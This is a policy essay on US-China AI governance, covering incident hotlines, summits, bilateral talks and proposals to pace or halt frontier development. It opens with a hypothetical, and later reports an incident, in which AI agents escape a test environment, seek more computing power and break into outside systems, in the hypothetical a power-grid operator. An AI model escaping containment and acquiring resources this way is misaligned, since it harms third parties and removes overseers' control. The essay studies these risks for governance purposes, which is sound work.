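Suppose countries A and B are in a dispute over a shipping lane, and a company in A is testing several hundred AI agents in what it believes is a closed environment. Some of the agents reach the internet, much as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, and look for more computing power. They break into a company in B that runs part of B's electricity grid. B's cyber-defence agency sees skilled intruders working from servers in A and moving faster than any human team could.

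Without a channel, B's analysts have to guess. They know that armed forces prepare for war by breaking into power grids, so they may well conclude that A is about to attack. A's government may not know about the escape. If B retaliates against A's networks, A will see an unprovoked attack, and each government will have good evidence that the other struck first.

If the two governments have a channel for warnings, the company reports the escape to A's government, which calls B. The caller explains what caused the damage and gives the internet addresses the agents are using, the passwords they have stolen and the time the break-in began. B's technicians compare these details with their own records and lock the agents out, while A shuts down the servers, which limits further damage.

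B can estimate how far to believe the caller using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Suppose B's analysts start out 80% sure that the break-in is deliberate. They expect A to send a detailed warning after 90% of accidents, and to send one as cover for 10% of deliberate attacks. The rule then gives these results.

| What B hears from A | Chance that the break-in is deliberate |
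|---|---|
| A bare denial, which A would issue in any case | 80% |
| A detailed warning | 31% |
| Nothing | 97% |
| Nothing, when A notices only half of its accidents in time | 87% |

A denial is no evidence of innocence here because a guilty government would issue one too. A detailed warning is persuasive only if attackers seldom send one. If A used such warnings as cover for half of its attacks, the 31% would rise to 69%.

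The last two rows show a danger of having a channel, which is that A's silence looks incriminating even if the company hasn't noticed the escape or is afraid to report it. So B should also use the line to ask questions, and A needs a domestic rule that makes companies report escapes at once. Another drawback is that by sending a warning, A reveals to a rival what its agents can do and which defences failed to hold them.

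A hotline is useless if nobody answers it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1971 is a stronger model because it settled in advance what to report and when. It required each government to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

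### Summits and scientific panels

Most of the multilateral work on AI since 2023 has gone into assessment and declarations. Four summits of governments and companies set its course.

| Summit | What governments signed | Who declined |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI | No major power; both the US and China signed |
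| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risk | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed inclusive and sustainable AI | The US and the UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US, China and the UK, endorsed a voluntary declaration on AI's benefits and trustworthiness | No major power |

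The number of signatures has grown as the declarations have moved away from the worst dangers. At Seoul, ministers discussed how much risk would be too much. In Paris, the British government refused to sign partly because the text had too little about national security, while the Americans objected to the general move towards regulation. Nearly everyone came back to sign the New Delhi text because it committed them to very little. At that summit, the head of the American delegation said that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

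The most useful result of the Bletchley summit was probably the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report describes the evidence on what AI can do, what could go wrong and which safeguards work. It makes no policy recommendations, which helps keep governments with opposing policies involved. Even so, the United States withheld its support from the second report, which weakens it as a common starting point for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

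National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models, do more technical work. Nine countries and the EU launched an international network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Members have tested the same models in parallel and compared their methods, so that testers in one country can interpret a worrying result from another. The network has since replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". China is not a member, and Chinese and American testers have no regular forum to compare results.

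The United Nations offers wider membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and summarise research each year without prescribing policy. Their mandate excludes military uses. In February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour of the panel's members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Meetings of the Global Dialogue are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

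At an annual conference in July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help poorer countries gain access to AI. At the same conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Such an organisation could give a say to countries that Western groups leave out, but it could also become exclusive itself. A base in Shanghai is also unlikely to make American officials take its warnings about AI more seriously.

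A shared assessment matters most to a government that doubts the danger, and the American government has been withdrawing from these bodies since 2025. As a result, cooperation depends largely on direct talks between the United States and China.

### The United States and China, from Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese side used part of the meeting to complain about American restrictions on its AI industry, and no second round followed. In Lima that November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was a single sentence that defined no terms and included no way to verify compliance. It also does not rule out AI in early-warning systems, where a false alarm could mislead the people making that decision.

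The talks resumed under President Trump. Chow reported that the two governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round on AI safety. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising, while the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* saw only uncertain promise in the new channels. The summit also produced the phrase "strategic stability". In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by it.

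Officials used trade negotiations to prepare for the next summit, in Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the two economic teams' exchanges on AI as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating an incident channel.

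Trump did not sound eager to set AI guardrails with China. On 24 September, the day he received Xi at the White House, he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi said the same day that AI should always remain under human control.

The summit's results were more substantial than Trump had suggested. China's list, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a China-US AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes both the Chinese and White House texts. They are almost identical, but the White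 House version uses "by November" instead of "in November" and "Super Intelligence (SI)" instead of "AI". The White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese government kept using "AI".

The difference in names does little harm, but neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Under the broad American definition of SI, a malfunctioning spam filter would qualify. The channel may also overlap with a second line. According to Xinhua, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". In the hypothetical break-in, officials in B might lose time deciding whether an intrusion into the power grid was an AI incident or a military one.

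In a speech on 10 November, covered in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge. Such an exchange would begin to fill the gap left by China's absence from the network of institutes, though a state that explains how it tests for a dangerous ability may also reveal that it has found one.

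### Shenzhen and the understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to communicate and coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control. The account does not mention the incident channel or the new dialogue, which was due to meet that month.

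Trump told the gathering that he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. He also told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails. They had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). These statements are compatible because two countries can agree on safeguards without creating global rules. They also mark a small change from September, when he wanted to leave everything as it was.

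Bessent made a more specific claim the next day, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. His wording, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), varied in scope. He spoke first of "any military decisions", then of AI not being autonomous for "major military actions", and later of no "major military operation" starting without a human being involved. The first version would cover a missile-defence system that fires in seconds, while the last might allow a general to approve a campaign and leave AI to choose every target.

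All three versions go well beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent did not say what counts as involvement, whether a cyberattack is a military operation, or how either side could tell if the other was complying. Xinhua's account contains nothing about a military understanding, though Xi's general remarks about human control are consistent with one. In February both countries had declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI that 35 others endorsed at a conference in Spain. For now, it is best to treat the understanding as one participant's report of a conversation.

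Bessent also argued that the understanding would survive competition over AI. In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead. His government had tightened its controls on AI chips three days before the meeting.

Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported on 5 December that Trump had said Xi would come. The summit suits a bilateral deal better than a global one. In July, Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, quoted sources who said the United States had hollowed out the G20's agenda. Trade will also leave the two leaders less time to discuss AI. Ng (2026) noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they have yet to settle mutual tariff cuts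 and that their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

### Cheap talk, or how arms control begins

Sceptics can point out that none of this has required anybody to give anything up. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it takes no sacrifice and binds nobody. Such messages can be informative when both sides want the same outcome, as in a trust dilemma, where both would like a joint pause. But even then, a state that secretly plans to race does better if its rival pauses, so it also has a reason to promise a pause. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this objection to promises in games of this type in 1990. A promise is persuasive only if breaking it would hurt the state that made it or be easy to detect.

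Talks may also help a government delay. Officials facing public alarm can point to a dialogue while their companies carry on, and a state that is behind can use the time to catch up. Each side suspects the other of similar motives. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Delay could be damaging if, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, capabilities get so far ahead of safety that rivals no longer want to pause.

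The political scientist Sarah Kreps explains the slow progress more charitably. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), she said that the US and Chinese governments both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both have declared AI valuable for global competition. On this view, modest talks are all that is feasible.

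Supporters reply that arms control started in the same way. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, about eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the partial test ban that August. They reached the accident agreement in 1971, and in 1972 they agreed on how to avoid incidents at sea and on the first limits on strategic weapons. Officials who had dealt with one another on small matters knew whom to call when larger ones arose. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing likewise need a habit of talking before an AI crisis comes. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, similarly saw the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' friendship (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*,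 2026).

The history is weaker evidence than it looks, because most successful treaties began with talks but so did most failures, and people remember the successes. The hotline also followed a crisis that had frightened both governments, and that crisis may explain the test ban better than the hotline does. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), but the outcome is still undecided. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) that the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks, and that the world needed more than "diplomatic theater".

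The criticism is strongest against summit declarations, which a government can sign and then ignore. It is weakest against an incident channel, because B's technicians can check a detailed warning against their own records and because averting a single war would justify decades of staffing the channel. Talks have not obviously displaced tougher policies either, given the new chip controls. The plan for a channel can still fail through neglect. Another communiqué would be a weaker sign of progress than a published definition of an incident, named officials on duty at all hours, a joint exercise or, above all, a warning about a real accident.

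Even a communication channel that works does not slow the race itself. The United States and the Soviet Union's combined stock of nuclear warheads almost doubled between 1963, when their hotline opened, and 1986.

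## Agreed limits on the pace of development

To slow the race, the United States and China would have to agree on a quantity that developers may not exceed, or may exceed only after passing certain checks. No such limit existed in early December 2026, but several groups have proposed limits, in documents ranging from a statement of a few paragraphs to a draft treaty with fifteen articles.

The mildest proposal is pacing, or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Amodei argued for it in two essays in the autumn of 2026. A moratorium goes further and halts a defined kind of development, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)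 drafted a moratorium for governments to adopt. MIRI, a non-profit, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like present methods. A third proposal, *AI 2040 Plan A*, is a detailed scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence by ten years. It comes from the AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

| | What it limits | Whom it binds | What developers may still do |
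|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | How fast capabilities grow, and how far AI may speed up its own development | One company at first, then companies in democracies, then other states if they agree | Train and release models after taking time for safety work |
| MIRI's draft agreement | The size of training runs, and research into better methods | All states that join, led by the US and China, with pressure on the rest | Run existing models, train small ones, build approved narrow systems |
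| Plan A | All new training at first, later any methods that governments agree are unsafe | The US and China, then the rest of the world | Use AI widely and build far more computing power |

### Pacing, and what one company can do alone

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July called for US support in building the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but not for a slowdown itself. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that he would also like laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

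Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the slowdown itself. He gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors. The second was the July escape of OpenAI's agents, whose targets included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The damage was small, but Amodei thinks that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe, and that such agents might exist within six to twelve months. He adds that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

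Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. Models then were too simple to show the faults that now matter, and he compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers are learning a great deal from current models about what can go wrong, so he thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom argues for a late pause for the same reason.

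The September plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination raises legal problems, so it would need government support.
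3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) lists five principles for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that keeps building better AI, faster and faster), and pacing of the frontier. He still considers a stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that developers can build AI safely, that the benefits are great, and that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first.

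So far the US government has backed checks on AI companies but not limits on their pace of development. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Companies can take all of these steps without delaying development.

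On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic, acting on its own, had put off pretraining its next model, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, in its December post *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is probably so small because other companies keep training and Anthropic is continuing its smaller research projects. The six weeks may still make Anthropic's next model safer, but postponing the first dangerous system by much longer requires all the companies near the front to wait.

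A shared speed limit appeals to the leading AI companies because it keeps competitors in their current order. Amodei writes that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that suit itself. That charge is weaker against rules that apply only at the frontier, where the leaders carry most of the burden. It is harder to answer when the competitors are countries. Amodei wants the United States to keep its chip export controls while it negotiates, so China would be agreeing to a pace at which it stays behind. A cap on capability would suit Beijing better and Washington less, because a country below the cap could catch up.

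### A moratorium on superintelligence

MIRI's draft does cap a level. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. They chose training compute instead, the total number of calculations that go into training a model, because it is easy to define and measure. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step. The draft has four rules:

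- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, states ban training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- For further training of a model that already exists, the ban begins at 10²³ FLOP.

These limits are strict. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used about three times that amount. People could go on using these models. The limits also determine how many chips a person may own without supervision. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need about two years for 10²⁴. The draft therefore requires states to move any larger group of chips into facilities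 that inspectors can monitor.

A cap on compute becomes weaker if researchers keep finding better methods. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model trained at the cap in five years could match one that takes 243 times as much compute today. To hold capability steady, the authorities would have to cut the cap by two-thirds each year. In little more than four years it would reach 10²² FLOP, which sixteen chips can perform in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much compute as two years of ordinary progress.

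The draft therefore bans research that advances towards superintelligence, with exceptions for safe, specialised work. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they consider it necessary here. They hope the restrictions can be narrow, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to stop.

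The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council on which each would have a veto. In an emergency, a technical body could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Other states that joined would have no vote, at least at first.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would burden industry and financial markets, give up the American lead, put secrets at risk during inspections and create powers that governments could abuse. On the risk of abuse, they argue that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence.

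Most readers will probably object first to the loss of benefits. Existing models would remain, and the technical body could approve large training runs for medicine or self-driving cars, but a halt would delay a general AI scientist, perhaps by decades. People whom superintelligence would have saved would also die. Amodei writes that his father died a few years before doctors found a cure for his disease. Scher and colleagues accept these losses because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. Whether decades are too long to wait depends on the same assumptions as Bostrom's calculations.

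Another objection is that governments could wait and stop later, when the danger is closer and researchers have better systems to study. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous system, and that chips will have spread further by then. Stopping late also requires harsher rules. Once a model can do much of the work of AI research, people can use it to find ways around the cap, so governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. The draft, dated November 2025, was designed for a stop before that point. According to Amodei, AI was already speeding up AI research by the summer of 2026, so a government that adopted the draft now might need the harsher rules.

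Development could also move to countries outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. Their draft agreement offers members access to AI infrastructure and denies chips to everyone else. It also allows sanctions, and ultimately sabotage or force, against anyone who tries to build superintelligence.

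Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the will to sign such an agreement, and sketch six stages by which they might get there:

1. The two presidents make a joint declaration on responsible AI, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. Officials set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and announce large training runs in advance.
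3. The two countries negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The full agreement takes effect and other countries join.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to solve alignment and to prepare for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.
6. The world develops superintelligence with those solutions in place.

The September summit produced a communication channel like those in the draft's second stage, but no promise to announce training runs. According to the draft, the early stages are useful even if the later ones never come, because they make an accidental war less likely. But they require so little of governments that two of them could stay at the second stage indefinitely while capabilities grew.

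### Plan A: a slowdown that keeps building computers

The AI Futures Project shares many of MIRI's fears but expects a full halt to collapse. In its scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the planners, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

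According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the two countries begin by declaring their computing infrastructure, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under a rule called Total Research Transparency. Companies must publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, but they keep the weights secret so that terrorists and hidden projects cannot copy a finished system. A government that dislikes a method it sees can propose a ban. *Plan A by AI 2040* describes progress in AI's cognitive abilities nearly stopping again around 2035, when AI matches the best human experts at almost all tasks. People wait until the end to hand control to AI systems that they have good reason to trust.

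Under Plan A, computing power grows enormously throughout the slowdown. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the planners gives two reasons for allowing this. First, if AI improves through better algorithms, a secret project can copy them, whereas governments can watch and guard buildings full of chips. Second, plentiful computing power lets developers accept a "safety tax", the planner's term for the efficiency lost by using a safer method. For example, many current models reason in written text that people can read. A model that reasoned in long strings of numbers might be more efficient but much harder to monitor. Two countries in a verified slowdown could agree to ban models that reason in numbers and use more chips to reach the same ability with models that reason in text.

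This design gives up much less of AI's benefit than a moratorium would. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that the world economy could double every year even during the slowdown. Such growth would be far outside anything in history, so his claim is a weak basis for dismissing the harms of delay. Still, a plan that lets people use AI as capable as human experts for years should capture many of the gains that a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would forgo.

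Plan A also addresses the complaint about incumbents more directly than pacing does. If every company can read the leaders' algorithms, a newcomer with enough money for chips can compete, and the planners expect many providers in many countries. The planners also expect the leading AI companies to oppose the plan strongly. But companies would have less reason to pay for safety research, since competitors could use the results for free. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* proposes large public subsidies to make up for this.

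Some critics think publishing algorithms is a mistake. A participant in the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* argued that AI has advanced largely because researchers shared their discoveries freely, and that somebody might publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. He would restrict sensitive research to people with security clearances. Another participant asked what would happen if the two governments then discovered such a method and each could run it without the other knowing. Secrecy would keep the method from everyone else, but the two main rivals would still be strongly tempted to cheat.

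Another weakness of Plan A is that it leaves open how the two governments would make decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan goes into great detail on making computing power visible but has no decision procedure. If American experts consider a new training method safe and Chinese experts do not, someone has to decide whether developers may use it. MIRI's draft settles this bluntly by letting either country's inspectors refuse permission above 10²² FLOP.

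### How a slowdown can backfire

Bostrom favours a brief, late pause in many cases, but he warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good". His models have a single decision-maker. In reality, the best date for superintelligence may be unattainable, or the only way to attain it may carry a serious risk of making the timing much worse. Trying to change the date can also have effects unrelated to timing.

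*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes how stopping AI development too early could backfire. Researchers would be studying systems unlike the ones that will matter. By the time dangerous systems appear, voters may have lost patience with pausing, careful developers may have lost their lead, and the world may have many more chips. The post estimates the chance of a great future at 20% with no slowdown, 50% with ten years of crude compute caps and 95% with ten years of Plan A carried out well. These are one person's guesses, and the last depends heavily on good execution. The post also estimates a 50% chance that the Plan A deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years, and a 20% chance that a secret project overtakes it or threatens to.

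If the risk is constant, a 50% chance of breakdown within ten years is about 7% a year. At that rate, a five-year agreement would have about a 71% chance of surviving intact, and a 25-year halt about 18%. The planners use this as an argument against long moratoriums. The figure may be too pessimistic for MIRI's draft, which would require a state that left to surrender its chips. But a country powerful enough to ignore the treaty could also ignore that clause.

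Plan A would itself make a breakdown more dangerous, because computing power would build up while developers held back. Tom Davidson calls this build-up "dry tinder" in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

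| If the deal breaks down in | Computing power, compared with 2030 | Speed of an explosion | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | One year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | Less than a day |

People could hardly respond to an intelligence explosion that took only a day. The shorter the explosion becomes, the more each government will fear that the other might start one in secret, and the more tempted it will be to go first. Companies would also accumulate knowledge of powerful algorithms that they had agreed not to use. How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. A faster race can hardly be worse for someone who thinks that an ordinary race would almost certainly kill everyone, but if someone puts that risk at 10%, perhaps because a shortage of computing power would have prevented an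 explosion, the deal could create a new danger.

The planners foresaw this problem and proposed Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. Each country would build its new data centres within easy reach of the other's forces, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each would destroy its own chips before the other could seize them. Both would then rely on smaller stocks of chips that roughly preserved the earlier balance of power.

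Davidson doubts that either country would go through with it. A government would have to detect cheating that its rival was trying hard to hide, and respond almost at once, since a delay of days could be fatal. It would also have to be willing to respond. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from launching a nuclear strike would here discourage it from destroying its rival's data centres, because it would expect to lose its own, along with the factories and robots that by then make up most of its economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate, since in the scenario it has more than half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much after the destruction.

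Davidson suggests first doing the opposite, by stopping the construction of chips and data centres and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. If that turned out to be unsafe, governments could still add computing power later, but they would find it very hard to destroy data centres that had become valuable. The argument is strong because it does not require anyone to know now which route is safer. Its main weakness is that software is much easier to steal than a data centre. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one contributor to the scenario also prefers to restrict the supply of chips, and thinks this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures.

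Secret projects are a danger in all these designs. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan replies that even a very competently run secret laboratory would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, the laboratory would make up for this shortfall in about three years. The reply is therefore convincing only if the deal also slows algorithm research or inspectors find the laboratory within that time.

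Some American critics assume that China would run such a laboratory. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Beijing favours arms control on AI because it intends to cheat, knowing that American companies mostly obey the law and that the Communist Party can make sure Chinese ones do not. It compares this to German conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct during the Cold War. If the critics are right, the United States should refuse any limit that depends on each country policing its own companies, including one where it slows its companies by law and China only promises to do the same. It might still accept a limit that American inspectors could check.

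### How a limit would end

A limit meant to be temporary needs a way to end, but designers have given this much less thought than the limit itself. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for models in earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer. None lists conditions under which the treaty has achieved its purpose and lapses. Most deal only with a state that wants to leave early. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons, for example, ran for 15 years, could be extended, and let either side withdraw at six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. The United States left the missile defence treaty under a similar clause in 2002. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still do not accept that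 it has left.

Finke assumes that NATO countries and China have agreed on a cap on training compute, much like MIRI's. They would end the limit by raising the cap in steps. He proposes four desiderata for the condition that triggers each step:

- **Accuracy.** It should be met when the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents of AI try to block it.
- **Sovereignty.** A state should have a plausible way out if it changes its mind about the risks. Otherwise it may refuse to sign, or cheat.
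- **Verifiability.** All parties should be able to agree that it has been met.
- **Precedent.** Governments trust arrangements that have worked before.

He ranks accuracy first and precedent last because he assumes that governments willing to sign an agreement would fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war. He then grades seven kinds of condition.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
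|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the limit has no planned end | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions for the parties to write later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

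"Preparedness" covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. It is the only condition that scores high on accuracy, but it is hard to define in a treaty. One approach is to pay testers to try to make a system produce harmful output, and to raise the cap if they fail. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours on a protected system and none of them defeated it on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Governments that had relied on the first result would have raised the cap too soon.

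The medium score for an absence of incidents seems too high. As Finke notes, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose, and the good behaviour of systems below the cap is poor evidence about systems above it.

He recommends that the agreement run for five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

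The four-month notice period for withdrawal is based on an estimate of how quickly a country outside the agreement could catch up. Suppose that such a country has enough chips to train a model at the cap and has started to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke reasons that this much notice would still let the members stay ahead. The period is fairly short, since about 72% of the international agreements in a sample of 86 had longer ones. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically build frontier AI.

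MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, differs from Finke's scheme mainly in what happens when the parties disagree. Finke's limit expires unless they agree to keep it, whereas MIRI's has no end date and can be relaxed only if both the United States and China consent. The draft suggests possible conditions for relaxing it, such as years of success in solving alignment problems and a scientific consensus that the methods work, but leaves the details open. The halt could therefore become permanent without anyone having chosen that. Either country could keep refusing to relax it, perhaps because it was behind and preferred that nobody advance. A state may leave with twelve months' notice, but it must first give up its large chip clusters or make them unusable, and the others may still use force if it tries to build superintelligence.

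Scher and colleagues reply that leaders can always shorten a long halt but may be unable to extend a short one, which is true if both leaders want to shorten it. Finke's scheme has the opposite fault, since a government that wants to race again only has to refuse every condition until the agreement runs out. Which fault is worse depends on how dangerous AI still is after seven years, and nobody can know that when the treaty is signed. One compromise would be to let the limit expire unless an international panel of scientists found the danger was still high, though Finke warns that states may see such a panel as a threat to their sovereignty.

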